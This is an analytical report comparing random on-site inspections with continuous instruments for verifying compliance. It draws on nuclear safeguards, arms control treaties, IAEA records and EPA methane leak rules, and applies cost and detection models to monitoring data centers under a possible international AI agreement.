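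Random visits are the first kind. In the worked example, making four visits a year to each of two sites gives a 33% chance of detecting a month-long violation at each site. Making all eight visits to one randomly chosen site gives a 55% chance there and no chance at the other, an average of 28% across the two sites.

Instruments are of the second kind, because half a set of cameras may leave a door unwatched. For the price of the eight visits, the inspectorate could instrument one of the two sites. If neither operator knew which site it was, the average detection probability would be 48%, better than either way of using the visits. But an operator will usually notice whether inspectors have installed anything. The inspectorate could fit identical housings at both sites and put working instruments in only one set, though the cost of the empty housings would reduce the saving.

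Avenhaus and Kilgour also found that fixed rules for distributing effort can waste much of it. For example, an agreement that guarantees every site the same number of inspections each year would stop the inspectorate from concentrating its effort on fewer sites when that works better. *Inspection and crime prevention* describes an extension by Hohzaki to any number of inspected parties with several facilities each, in which the inspector first works out the best use of any given sum within each party and then divides the total budget among the parties. A treaty body could do the same with states and their data centers.

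Spreading visits across sites can be the wrong choice when the goal is deterrence. Avenhaus and Canty (2011), in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, treat deterring illegal behavior as the basic purpose of verification, and by that standard a small chance of detection may achieve nothing. Suppose three unconnected operators own one site each, and each needs a 50% chance of detection to be deterred. That takes seven random visits a year per site, or 21 in total. With only 14, the inspectorate can deter two operators by visiting only their sites, whereas spreading the visits evenly gives a 37% chance of detection at each site and deters none. If a single operator owns all three sites, concentrating the visits on two is useless, because the operator will use the uninspected one.

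#### Sites of unequal importance

An operator with several sites will choose the one where the gain from a violation is greatest after allowing for the risk. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (Ward and Schneider, 2016) simulates this kind of choice for an enrichment plant. The inspector has a limited budget and a list of measures based on IAEA practice, and the operator has a list of ways to cheat. The program computes the chance of detection for each pair of strategies, weights it by the amount and quality of material the operator would obtain, and repeats the game until neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

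An earlier version under the same title added a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. The inspector's best plan was to strengthen both plants until they were equally unattractive to the operator, which may need different spending and different chances of detection at each. For example, if a successful violation is worth three times as much at one site as at another, and the operator loses only the gain when caught, an 80% chance of detection makes the first site as unattractive as a 40% chance makes the second.

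Some sites may need no inspection. McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, modeled smugglers who hide goods at sites of different capacity. The inspector buys teams of different price and accuracy and assigns at most one to each site. In equilibrium, the best teams go to the largest sites, and the smallest sites can go uninspected because even a full load there is worth less than what the smugglers hide elsewhere. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2023) shows for a similar game that an inspector with more resources leaves out fewer sites, and eventually none. Under an AI agreement, the equivalent sites would be data centers too small to complete a forbidden run in any reasonable time.

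McCann and Dahan applied their model to drug smuggling through American ports, with $1 million a year to spend on teams that cost between $150,000 and $400,000. The most expensive team was 87% accurate and the cheapest 50%. A team could check at most 3.8% of a port's containers in a week, so even the best had only about a 3% chance of finding a given package. Under these conditions, removing uncertainty about what the smugglers were likely to ship raised the value of the drugs seized by $20 million a year in California and $7 million in Florida.

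In their model the inspector also gains nothing by hiding how good its teams are, because the smugglers' best plan doesn't depend on it. This holds only while the inspector can move the teams at random. With fixed instruments, an operator can take advantage of knowing which one is weak.

#### Which site to instrument first

Suppose an operator has three sites, and the same forbidden activity would take a week at the large one, a month at the medium one and three months at the small one. With the worked example's other values, a 90% chance of detection requires 47, 23 and 10 random visits a year respectively, which cost $4 million in total. Instruments cost $400,000 a year at each site (a simplification, given how M grows). Replacing the visits with instruments saves $1.95 million a year at the large site, $750,000 at the medium site and $100,000 at the small one. An inspectorate should therefore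 install instruments first where the violation would take the least time, which will often be the largest site.

With less money, the best plan maximizes the detection probability at the worst-protected site. The number of visits can differ between sites, and the figures in the table are yearly averages.

| Yearly budget | Best plan | Detection at the weakest site |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 10 visits, most of them to the large site | 25% |
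| $800,000 | Instruments at the large site, 8 visits to the others | 43% |
| $1 million | Instruments at the large and medium sites, 4 visits to the small one | 61% |
| $1.2 million | Instruments at all three | 95% |

The first set of instruments becomes worth buying at a budget of about $680,000 and the second at about $970,000. Below $680,000, instruments at one site would use so much of the budget that the other sites would be worse protected than under visits alone. The last $200,000 brings the largest gain, so an inspectorate that can nearly afford instruments at every site has a good case for asking its members for the rest.

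#### Sites nobody has declared

All this spending goes to sites the inspectorate knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into several goals, including checking the declared uses of computing, accounting for all use of known data centers, and making sure there are no hidden ones. A verification scheme has to meet every goal, because a state that wants to cheat can exploit whichever one is neglected.

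How much to spend on searching for hidden sites depends on how much a hidden site costs to build. Suppose a violation is worth $100 million and building a secret data center for it costs an extra $40 million. If inspectors have a 30% chance of finding the secret site, the operator's expected gain is $70 million minus the $40 million, or $30 million. A 70% chance of detection at a declared site leaves the same expected gain, again ignoring penalties. Raising detection at declared sites from 70% to 95% would then push the operator toward the hidden site without lowering its expected gain, so the money would be better spent on the search. Very large violations are easier to find because large data centers are harder to hide.

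Savings at declared sites can offset part of the cost of the search. According to teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), routine inspections at an ordinary power reactor fall from about four a year to one when a state accepts an "additional protocol", which gives the IAEA wider access to look for undeclared activity. But the IAEA needs more staff in the early years (about five in Japan and Canada), and its costs eventually fall by only about 5%. Lowering the detection goal in such states also cuts the measurements at Boyer and colleagues' largest plant from 1,284 a year to 457.

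### Combining instruments with visits

Sherwin's point that a sensor also needs some inspections applies to an inspectorate's instruments, because some failures don't show in the data and only someone on site would find them. For example, a camera may have shifted so that it no longer covers a door, or a sensor may report normal readings after it has stopped measuring.

Suppose an instrument fails unnoticed at a rate of φ a year, and inspectors check it every T years and repair it if needed. If φT is small, the chance of a failure between two checks is about φT. A failure at a random moment lasts T/2 on average before the next check, so the instrument is not working for about φT/2 of the time. With one unnoticed failure every five years, that is 10% of the time with yearly checks, 2.5% with quarterly checks and 0.8% with monthly checks.

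If each check has only a 50% chance of finding the fault, the blind share triples, to 7.5% with quarterly checks. Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade modeled such imperfect checks on protection systems, which operate only in emergencies, so they can fail unnoticed. They found that replacing the system before it fails compensates for poor-quality inspection. An inspectorate that doubts its tests could similarly replace its instruments on a schedule, whatever the tests show.

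The best interval balances the cost of checking against the violations a blind instrument would miss. If undetected violations would cost an expected μL a year without monitoring, the yearly cost is c/T + μLφT/2, which is lowest at

T = √(2c/(φμL))

With c at $50,000, φ at 0.2 and μL at $1 million, T is about eight and a half months. Checks then cost about $71,000 a year, and the violations missed during failures cost the same. The visits for false alarms and reported outages, listed in the cost ledger as one and a half a year, could replace some of these checks if inspectors test every instrument on each visit. But these visits come at irregular times, so failures would go undetected about twice as long as with the same number of evenly spaced checks.

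#### Failures that are not accidents

The estimate of φT/2 applies only to accidental failures. An operator that deliberately causes a failure can do so just after a check and have the whole interval T before the next one. During that time, the instrument's 95% chance of detecting a violation is replaced by the chance that the next check reveals the interference, plus whatever chance visits have of finding the violation itself.

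This sets a minimum number of visits, which depends on what the inspectorate needs. If proof after the fact is enough and interference leaves lasting evidence, such as a broken seal, one or two checks a year may do. If the inspectorate has to stop the violation and interference doesn't trigger an alert, the time between checks must be shorter than the shortest violation worth committing. If that violation takes a month, more than twelve checks a year are needed, which would cost more than the instruments. Spending on ways to detect interference remotely therefore saves many visits.

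A second instrument that covers the same spot also helps. With quarterly checks, a single instrument is blind for about nine days a year on average, while two are blind at the same time for only about seven hours if their failures are unrelated. Two cameras that share a power supply, or come from one supplier with a design flaw, may fail together.

Several instruments that each cover a different door have the opposite effect. If each of 20 instruments is out of action 2.5% of the time, at least one is out of action about 40% of the time. An operator that can tell which one has failed can wait for a failure and then use that door undetected.

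Required checks also shorten the break-even duration at a single site. If the instruments in the worked example need four visits a year that no other trip can replace, M/c rises from 8 to 12 and the break-even duration falls from 116 days to 72.

#### Adding up the detection probabilities

*Combining Inspection and Unattended Monitoring* (Jarman and Smith, 2016), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, proposes a statistical framework for choosing the mix of the two methods at nuclear plants. It compares unattended monitoring of all declared material with traditional sampling by inspectors, based on how likely each is to detect a loss over time, and shows how to combine them. An inspectorate could use the framework to balance the two under limits on cost and delay, though Jarman and Smith call their loss scenarios simplistic.

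The probability of detecting a violation rises faster with instruments than with visits. With the assumed values, instruments reach 95% within days and stay there, while four random visits a year reach 6% after a week, 55% after three months and 96% after a year. If the two methods fail independently, the combined probability is one minus the product of their chances of missing the violation, which gives 95% after a week, 98% after three months and 99.8% after a year. Visits therefore add little against short violations.

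#### Attended and unattended measurement at enrichment plants

Boyer and colleagues worked out such a mix in detail. Under the standard approach, inspectors measure cylinders on site and send some samples to a laboratory, which is slow and expensive. The study compared this with three unattended systems: one for which the IAEA had written target specifications, one that uses neutron detectors, and one that combines the operator's own scales with a monitor that measures enrichment in the pipes. The table gives the number of laboratory samples needed each year at the largest plant.

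| Method | Samples for 50% detection | Samples for 10% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors measure on site | 356 | not calculated |
| IAEA target specifications | 493 | 77 |
| Neutron detectors | 242 | 38 |
| Operator's scales and enrichment monitor | 58 | 11 |

For the same level of detection, the system built to the IAEA's specifications needs more laboratory samples than inspectors do. This is probably because the specifications allow much larger errors in weight than a scale would make, and extra samples have to compensate for them. Instruments don't reduce the work of inspection if they measure less accurately than people.

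The last column shows where most of the saving comes from. Boyer and colleagues argue that because the unattended systems would monitor every cylinder that passes through the plant, laboratory samples only have to catch small falsifications, and a 10% chance of catching them is enough. Inspectors could then collect the samples in four to seven unannounced visits a year, and use the same visits to check the instruments for tampering and repair them. The case for less sampling depends on these checks because it assumes that the instruments work.

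Boyer and colleagues then considered a complete system failure that the IAEA discovers only at the next data transmission. With weekly transmission, one failure a year lets eight cylinders pass unmeasured at the smallest plant and 96 at the largest. With monthly transmission, 24 and 412 pass unmeasured. A week's product at the largest plant contains more than 16 significant quantities. They concluded that a small plant can tolerate at most a month without data in a year, and a large one at most a week. Sites with a fast process need frequent data even if nobody plans to respond quickly, because the transmission interval limits how much material can pass unmeasured during an unnoticed failure.

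Some operators may not want to send detailed data off site. The study suggests transmitting only a daily colored status for each plant, from green (normal) to red (too much data lost to verify anything), and sending the measurements less often. Inspectors could travel when the color changes as well as on random dates. However, a green status includes no measurements that the IAEA could use to confirm that the instruments worked properly.

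The study contains no prices, so it can't show whether the mix is cheaper. Boyer and colleagues wrote that confirming a reduction in inspection effort and cost would take more analysis. They also warned that an unreliable system would create extra work for everyone, because inspectors would have to investigate every false alarm and failure.

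## Costed comparisons from arms control and nuclear safeguards

Few studies estimate the cost of both on-site visits and continuous monitoring for the same task. Most of these studies date from 1996 to 2000, when the United States and Russia were planning deeper cuts in their nuclear arsenals and American laboratories were estimating the cost of verifying them. Their figures are forecasts, not records of actual spending, and are in the dollars of the time.

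### Taking warheads apart at Pantex

The United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear warheads at the Pantex plant in Texas. Warheads wait in a storage area, Zone 4, until workers move them to Zone 12, take them apart in special rooms and return the plutonium parts to Zone 4. In the late 1990s a Department of Energy study group worked out how foreign inspectors could confirm dismantlement under a future treaty. The study's central chapter, *Warhead Dismantlement Monitoring Options*, describes four schemes, and an appendix estimates what each would cost the plant.

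| Option | What inspectors check | Cost of first inspection, with site changes | Cost of each later visit | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storage area, and warheads on their way to and from the gate of Zone 12 | $2.5 million | $0.12 million | $1.5 million |
| 2 | Option 1, plus a permanent portal around part of Zone 12 | $12 million | not applicable | $7.0 million |
| 3 | Option 1, plus each warhead's route to the room where workers take it apart | $6.5 million | $0.2 million | $2.5 million |
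| 4 | Option 3, plus the dismantlement itself, in person or by camera | $6.5 million | $0.2 million | $2.5 million |

Option 1 is the closest to periodic inspection. Up to ten inspectors visit twelve times a year for five working days each time, check the storage magazines against the plant's declarations and take radiation measurements. It also includes some continuous monitoring, with cameras on the magazines recording between visits. Option 2 keeps all of this and adds a portal, a guarded gate through which everything entering or leaving part of Zone 12 must pass. Inspectors can staff the portal day and night, while eight cameras cover the walls.

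At $0.12 million a visit, the $7.0 million yearly cost of Option 2 would pay for 58 visits. With that cost ratio, a 90% detection requirement, p = 0.9 and no traces, the formula gives a break-even violation length of about 16 days. Permanent monitoring would be cheaper only for violations shorter than that. Option 2 also costs $9.5 million more to start. Spread over seven years at 5%, this adds $1.6 million a year and lowers the break-even length to 13 days.

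The 16-day figure illustrates the prices but can't be used to choose between the options for Pantex, because they watch different places. Under Option 1 the inspectors stop at the gate of Zone 12, so no number of visits would show them what happens inside. The formula's other assumptions also fit badly. Fifty-eight five-day visits is more than one a week, so the inspectors would in effect be living at the plant. The study assumed 30 days' notice for eight of the twelve visits and 48 hours' notice for the other four. The plant could fit a 16-day violation between the eight visits with 30 days' notice, and the four short-notice visits, if they came at random, would have about a 15% chance of catching it.

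The table omits several costs, including the inspectors' pay, their equipment and most of their travel. The American agency that escorted foreign inspectors expected to spend about $15,500 on each visit (calculated), and about $200,000 a year under any of the options. The study group treated lost production as an effect on operations and gave it no dollar value. It also assumed that the department would rewrite the plant's rules so that other work could continue during inspections, and warned that costs would otherwise be considerably higher.

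Even so, the plant would spend $120,000 on each visit, eight times the $15,000 that the data center cost ledger assigned to the site. The study group named intrusiveness as the largest influence on cost, because the more inspectors can see, the more the plant has to move, cover up and train its staff for. A company that wants to hide its chips' workload from foreign inspectors might face some of the same expense, so $15,000 could be too low for a data center with valuable secrets.

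Option 4 is a better guide to the price of instruments than Option 2. In the version with cameras, 49 cameras (calculated) would cover the four cells and eleven bays where workers take warheads apart. The yearly cost is $2.5 million, the same as for Option 3, which follows warheads only to the door. The estimates are too rough to show that the cameras cost nothing, but they do show that a portal with resident inspectors costs far more. The portal needs a loading dock, offices, a break room and staff around the clock, and would take about two years to build. The break-even formula gives about 45 days using Option 4's yearly cost alone, or about 35 days if its extra start-up cost is included.

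### Storing the plutonium

Pantex stores the plutonium cores, or pits, of dismantled warheads. In the 1990s the United States offered to let the IAEA inspect some of its excess plutonium. Abrams, Nilsen and colleagues (1996), in *The International Inspection of a U.S. Excess With and Without Remote Monitoring*, estimated what the Department of Energy would spend to prepare for and host such inspections at a pit store. They priced a remote monitoring system that used proven technology, then repeated the calculation at several multiples of that price. The system paid for itself within a decade at every price they considered.

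The payback period depends heavily on how many visits the instruments replace. In the worked example, the instruments cost $1 million to buy and install and $227,000 a year to run, including false alarms and repairs. Each visit costs $50,000. The table shows the purchase price divided by the yearly saving, ignoring interest, for this system and for one that costs twice as much to buy.

| Visits replaced each year | Payback at $1 million | Payback at $2 million |
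|---|---|---|
| 4 | never | never |
| 6 | 14 years | 27 years |
| 8 | 6 years | 12 years |
| 12 | 3 years | 5 years |

Replacing four visits saves $200,000 a year, which is less than the instruments cost to run, so they would not pay for themselves at any purchase price. Once the savings exceed the running costs, the payback period shortens quickly with each additional visit replaced.

A system expected to pay for itself within a decade may not last long enough to do so, because manufacturers at the Brookhaven meeting often supported their equipment for only five to seven years. The Abrams study also counted only the department's costs. The IAEA would have saved on travel but would have had to pay analysts to review the data, so the balance for both parties together could be better or worse.

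Two years later Abrams and Nilsen (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Pits*, estimated the cost of the first ten years of IAEA verification at the same plant for different frequencies of visits. They found that any measure, diplomatic or technical, that met the IAEA's requirements with fewer visits could save substantial amounts. If the IAEA agreed to come half as often because it trusted the seals on the containers, the department would save as much in hosting costs as if cameras had halved the visits, and it would not have to buy the cameras.

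Verification could also cost significantly more than routine storage of the pits. A pit store needs little day-to-day attention, so the visits are a large part of the activity there. A data center costs far more to run, so verification would be a smaller share of its running costs.

### Watching 154 missile silos

The most complete comparison concerns missiles. START II, a treaty that never took effect, would have required Russia to eliminate its 154 SS-18s, large silo-based missiles that carry ten warheads each. In 1997 the US and Russian presidents agreed that by the end of 2003 both countries would disarm the missiles they had to eliminate, for example by removing the warheads, and that they would destroy them by the end of 2007. Russia could therefore have secretly put the warheads back during those four years.

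Edenburn and Trost (2000), in *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis*, priced nine ways to detect Russia reloading its missiles. They assumed that Russia could reload eight missiles a day, taking 12 hours for each. The ten warhead inspections a year that START allowed would have had a little less than a 25% chance of discovering the reloading before all 154 missiles were ready. Edenburn and Trost set a much stricter requirement, a 90% chance of discovery before 30 missiles were ready, which would leave less than four days to detect it. The table shows what eight of the nine methods would cost.

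| Method | Inspections of a silo per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors open silos at random and count warheads | about 2,000 | about $20 million |
| Inspectors read sensors on the silo doors at random | about 2,000 | about $4.5 million |
| Resident teams drive past closed silos at random | about 9,000 | $11.2 million |
| Aircraft photograph silos at random | about 9,000 | about $3 million |
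| Satellites photograph silos at random | about 9,000 | about $46 million |
| Resident teams pass every silo at least every 12 hours | over 112,000 | $44.9 million |
| Unmanned aircraft pass every silo every 12 hours | over 112,000 | $9.0 million |
| Sensors on the doors transmit by satellite | one service visit to each silo | $3.6 million |

The satellite figure looks too high. At the study's own price of $4,000 per silo, 9,000 images cost $36 million. Satellites would then cost less than the resident teams that pass every silo every 12 hours, but still at least eight times as much as any of the three cheapest methods.

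The difference between 2,000 and 9,000 inspections comes from what an inspector can see. If Russian crews handled eight missiles a day and spent half a day on each, they would be working on four silos at any moment. An aircraft that photographs a random silo would have a 4-in-154 chance, or 2.6%, of finding an open door. By the random-visit formula, a 90% chance of finding at least one with such a small p takes about 88 photographs in less than four days, or about 8,500 a year, close to the study's 9,000.

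An inspector who reads a door sensor also finds silos that someone opened earlier and closed again. By the time 30 missiles are ready, the chance that an inspection finds an opened silo has risen to 19%, which cuts the number of inspections needed by more than three-quarters. The sensor is an unattended recorder in the sense used earlier.

Sending the sensor data by satellite saves another $0.9 million a year. The transmitting sensors cost about $0.5 million a year more in equipment, but one yearly trip to each silo replaces a team that travels all the time. The saving does not include the value of a faster warning.

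#### The falling price of a visit

The study also shows that c depends on how often inspectors come. A single trip to count the warheads in one silo costs $142,000, because seven inspectors each spend ten days on it and inspect on only one of them. A team that lives in Russia and works full time can inspect 639 silos a year for $6.1 million, or about $9,600 each (calculated), which is more than 90% less.

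The break-even formula holds the cost per visit, c, constant, so it overstates the cost of frequent visits. If basing a team near the site cut the cost per visit by two-thirds, the 47 visits a year needed to detect week-long violations in the worked example would cost about $780,000 instead of $2.4 million, still nearly twice as much as the instruments. For month-long violations, 23 visits at the lower price would cost about $380,000, slightly less than the instruments. An inspectorate with several data centers in one region should therefore get a price for a resident team before it buys equipment based on the formula.

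#### How firm the ranking is

Edenburn and Trost regarded the three cheapest methods as competitive because their costs lie within a factor of two. The order depends partly on the number of years over which each cost is spread. They spread the cost of the sensors over four years, since the missiles would be gone after that, but spread the cost of the aircraft over ten because the aircraft could move on to other work. If the transmitting sensors also served for ten years, they would cost about $2.0 million a year (calculated from the study's figures), clearly less than the aircraft. An agreement might cover a data center indefinitely, so the longer period is the better comparison for data centers if the equipment lasts that long.

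The ranking also depends on the deadline and the required detection probability. If the inspectorate only has to discover the reloading before all 154 missiles are ready, it has 19 days instead of four, and about 100 inspections that check what happened earlier are enough for a 90% detection probability. The cheapest options are then satellites or aircraft that photograph opened silos. With the four-day deadline, satellites are cheapest only when the required detection probability is below about 20%. This agrees with the single-site model, in which shorter deadlines and higher required detection probabilities favor instruments.

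Two weaknesses could reverse the result. The first is that the study left false alarms, equipment failures and tampering out of its costs, though it called transmitting sensors the least certain option on these points. A special trip by a small team would cost about $64,000 (calculated from the study's rates), so 14 false alarms a year, or one per silo every 11 years, would cancel the $0.9 million advantage over sensors that inspectors read on site. A resident team already reading the sensors would handle a false alarm at almost no extra cost.

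The aircraft need clear skies, but the sky is overcast 40% to 60% of the time from November to January at the weather stations nearest the western missile fields. Russia could have timed its reloading for bad weather. The flights would also have to come with much less than 12 hours' notice. Otherwise, the crews could close the silo doors before the aircraft arrived, and the flights would be no better than visits on known dates.

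### Resident inspectors at missile factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect on 1 June 1988, gave each side the right to monitor the gate of one factory on the other's territory. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* puts the limit at 30 resident inspectors. The Americans monitored a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, that had made the SS-20 missile, and the Soviets monitored one in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. According to DTRA, the American defense agency responsible for such inspections, both operations ended on 31 May 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights expired. START also provided for portal monitoring at two sites in the former Soviet Union and one in the United States.

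The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimates costs for five accords, including START and a chemical weapons agreement. It was written while the INF portals were operating but does not cover the INF Treaty. Its totals combine the costs of compliance and inspection and rely on treaty drafts from the summer of 1990, so they can't be used to work out the cost of a single portal.

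In their silo study, Edenburn and Trost budgeted $160,000 a year for each inspector, including overhead, plus $200 a day for living expenses, four international flights and 60% for management. Keeping 30 posts filled every day of the year takes about 50 people, who would cost roughly $17 million a year at those rates (calculated), excluding equipment and escorts. This is an upper estimate because 30 is the treaty maximum, and a smaller team would cost proportionally less.

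The same money would pay for about 117 single trips to count warheads, but visits would have been nearly useless for monitoring what left the Votkinsk factory. A truck can carry a missile out in minutes, and the factory looks the same afterwards. Suppose the whole operation took an hour and left no traces, and a visit during that hour had a 90% chance of detecting it (p = 0.9). Inspectors would then need about 22,400 random visits a year for a 90% chance of catching it, so they had to watch the exit continuously.

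#### Why New START relied on visits

The two governments agreed to end continuous monitoring at Votkinsk by the date START expired, or earlier if a new treaty replaced it, according to an agreement published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. New START, which they signed in 2010, did not include the portals and relied on visits, data exchanges and each side's own satellites.

Greater trust is one explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2010) suggests that after the Cold War each country may have been more confident that the other intended to comply, though both still wanted to check. In the total-cost model, more confidence means a lower expected rate of violations, μ, which favors visits over continuous monitoring.

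What each treaty limited probably mattered too. New START capped each side's deployed missiles and warheads. A missile above the limit has to sit at a base for months to be of military use, so a visit on any of those days can find it. The INF Treaty banned the production of certain missiles, and a violation at a factory would be brief. Periodic visits can therefore verify a limit on a stock, but a ban on a flow requires people or equipment at the gate. An AI agreement would limit both a stock, the chips at a site, and a flow, the computations that pass through them.

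No published explanation of the change includes cost as a measured factor, and negotiators accepted less information about production and spent less. New START therefore isn't evidence that visits were cheaper for the same level of detection.

### How many days the IAEA has saved

The IAEA has more experience than anyone else in replacing inspectors' visits with instruments. It began sending data from some unattended systems to its headquarters in 1998, partly to reduce the number of inspections. By 2022 it was receiving about 1,790 data streams from 32 states.

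The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010. Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, so the saving would be about 2% of that total, though the two figures use different units and years. If a saved person-day is worth what the IAEA's inspection divisions now spend per day in the field, about €4,900, the saving comes to about €1.4 million a year (calculated). That is a useful sum compared with the cost of a data connection, but small compared with the €25 million the agency budgets for all its instruments. However, the IAEA bought most of those instruments for reasons other than saving visits, and many of them measure things that inspectors could not have measured by visiting more often.

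The 277 days are also the agency's own estimate of how many days its inspectors would have spent without the data. An outside check came in 2024, from a regression on the IAEA's published figures for 1980 to 2022. It estimated how the number of person-days in a year changes with each variable while the others stay the same. The variables were the amount of nuclear material, the number of facilities, the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants, the number of states with an additional protocol, the number of remote data streams, the number of states under "integrated safeguards", voluntary contributions, and the year.

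Integrated safeguards are the lighter regime that a state can receive after it accepts an additional protocol and the IAEA concludes that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. In the full model, each additional state under this regime was associated with about 176 fewer person-days a year, and each additional remote data stream with about 2.5 more. Voluntary contributions had almost no effect.

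#### Why the regression can't settle it

Neither number makes sense if taken literally. At 2.5 person-days each, the 1,790 data streams would have added about 4,500 person-days of inspection a year, although their purpose is to reduce inspectors' travel. At 176 person-days each, the 69 states under integrated safeguards in 2022 would have saved over 12,000 person-days a year, nearly as many as inspectors now spend in the field. Some of those states have little nuclear industry and never had close to 176 days of inspection a year to cut.

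The most likely explanation for the data-stream result is that the IAEA installs data streams where its work is growing. A large new enrichment plant needs both more inspectors and more instruments, so the two rise together without either causing the other. The model includes the number of such plants but not their size or how difficult they are to inspect. Inspectors may also have used the time they saved for other tasks at the same sites, in which case the instruments improved the inspections without shortening them.

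The data are also limited to one observation per year, 43 at most, for eight variables that mostly rose together. The IAEA changed how it counted remote monitoring, reporting facilities in some years and states or individual systems in others. The analysis removed the weakest variables one at a time, including the data streams, until only the additional protocol, integrated safeguards and the year remained.

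The result for integrated safeguards is more stable but has a similar problem. In the regression, the additional protocol added about as many person-days as integrated safeguards saved, so a state that adopted both would end up close to where it began. Because a state must have a protocol before it can have integrated safeguards, the regression can't easily separate the two effects. When the outcome was the number of inspections instead of person-days, integrated safeguards had a significant effect (about ten fewer inspections per state) only if the model left out the workload variables.

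People who know the inspections give smaller and more believable estimates. Cooley and colleagues estimated a saving of several hundred days of inspection at light-water reactors, the most common type. Xerri and Nackaerts estimated in 2004 that integrated safeguards would save about 5% of all person-days, and about 20% at reactors and at plants that make ordinary reactor fuel.

#### Savings from instruments and savings from rules

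Under integrated safeguards, routine visits to reactors drop from four a year to one because the IAEA can allow itself a year, instead of three months, to detect the diversion of spent fuel. It accepts slower detection because the additional protocol gives it other grounds for confidence in the state. The change requires no new equipment, but it does have a staff cost, since analysts and inspectors have extra work in the early years.

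Instruments reduce visits in a different way, by replacing them, but only if the inspection rules allow it. A camera that transmits its pictures can make a quarterly check of a spent fuel pond unnecessary only if the rules accept the pictures in place of the visit. If the instruments in the worked example are installed at a site where the agreement still requires four visits a year, the total is $600,000, compared with $400,000 for eight visits without instruments. The instruments then save no money, though they may still be worth buying for the better detection.

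Person-days also don't capture some of the value of remote data. During the pandemic, and at nuclear plants in Ukraine during the war, data streams let the IAEA monitor nuclear material that its inspectors could hardly reach. Comparing the two regimes only by their costs in a normal year leaves out this benefit, although in a year of pandemic or war a visit can cost many times c or be impossible.

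An AI agreement could state from the start how many fewer visits a data center would receive for each year its instruments report without a gap, and it could restore those visits after an outage. The operator would then have a reason to protect the power supply and the data link, because each failure would lead to more visits.

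## Methane leak detection as a tested case of the same choice

Natural gas is mostly methane, a strong greenhouse gas, and it escapes from oil and gas sites through worn valves, loose fittings and open hatches. Operators survey for leaks several times a year, usually with a handheld infrared camera that makes the gas visible, and must repair what they find by a deadline. Companies now sell sensors that stay on site, so regulators have had to decide when sensors may replace surveys. Engineers have tested these sensors by releasing known amounts of gas without telling the vendors when.

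### How the 2024 rule trades frequency against sensitivity

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its current methane rule in March 2024. Well sites with major equipment need four camera surveys a year and more frequent rounds in which staff look, listen and smell for leaks. Jenks, Dobie and Leahy (2023) explain in *EPA’s Final Methane Rule* that operators may instead use another method, such as a methane sensor on an aircraft, if they use it often enough. The required frequency depends on the smallest leak the method finds 90% of the time. The table shows the frequencies in force in 2026, from CustomsMobile's *Table 1 to Subpart OOOOb of Part 60*.

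| Smallest leak found 90% of the time | Screenings a year | Yearly camera survey as well |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 kg per hour | 4 | No |
| up to 2 kg per hour | 6 | No |
| up to 5 kg per hour | 12 | No |
| up to 10 kg per hour | 6 | Yes |
| up to 15 kg per hour | 12 | Yes |

Until 9 March 2026, operators could also screen four times a year with a method that finds leaks of 3 kg per hour. EPA meant this option to give developers time to improve their instruments.

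Under the rule, a method that is five times less sensitive needs three times as many screenings, while the visit formulas require five times as many visits from a method that is five times less likely to succeed. The rule can be more lenient because a less sensitive method still finds the largest leaks, which release much of the gas.

The text of the rule from J. J. Keller Compliance Network sets separate requirements for continuous monitors. A system must be able to detect methane emissions of 0.40 kg per hour, produce an emission rate at least once every 12 hours and transmit its data at least once a day. It may be down for at most 10% of the time over 12 months, and it counts as down whenever any one of its monitors is. A system of 20 monitors that fail independently would therefore meet this limit only if each were down no more than about 0.5% of the time (calculated).

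The operator must investigate only when average emissions exceed a baseline by a set amount. To set the baseline, it inspects and repairs the whole site, then averages emissions over 30 operating days. At a site with major equipment, the limit is either 1.6 kg per hour above the baseline over 90 days or 21 kg per hour above it over seven days. Both limits work out to about 3.5 tonnes of gas (calculated), so they differ mainly in urgency. The operator has five days to investigate and take first steps after exceeding the seven-day limit, and 30 days after exceeding the 90-day limit.

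The next table compares the monitors with quarterly camera surveys for a steady leak. It assumes that the surveys find every leak and that the site otherwise stays at its baseline. All figures are calculated from the rule.

| Leak rate | Average time until a quarterly survey | Gas lost by then | Time until the monitor's limit | Gas lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg per hour | 46 days | 1.1 tonnes | never | grows until someone finds the leak |
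| 5 kg per hour | 46 days | 5.5 tonnes | 29 days | 3.5 tonnes |
| 20 kg per hour | 46 days | 22 tonnes | 8 days | 3.8 tonnes |
| 100 kg per hour | 46 days | 110 tonnes | 2 days | 4.8 tonnes |

A monitor that can detect methane leaks of 0.40 kg per hour may record a leak of 1 kg per hour for years without anyone being required to fix it, if the leak is below the alarm threshold. The threshold matters as much as the monitor's sensitivity, so a cost model that uses only the sensitivity will overestimate what the monitor achieves.

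#### The rule's status in 2026

The rule still stands, but EPA wants to weaken it. The agency's latest proposal is dated 27 October 2026, and EPA expects it to save $45 billion (*2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry*, 2026). Holland & Knight's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions To Oil And Natural Gas Methane Standards* (2026) describes two options for reducing requirements at well sites. One covers sites producing no more than the equivalent of 15 barrels of oil a day, and the other covers all wells in conventional formations. Under either option, staff would check for leaks only by sight, sound and smell, four times a year.

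EPA estimates that this part of the proposal could save $39 billion by 2050 and add 88 million short tons of methane emissions. That is about $440 saved per extra ton (calculated). By the total-cost criterion, the change is worthwhile only if a ton of methane causes less than about $440 of damage. This is a rough test, because some of the savings come from cheaper pumps and other equipment, and the proposal would also increase other pollutants.

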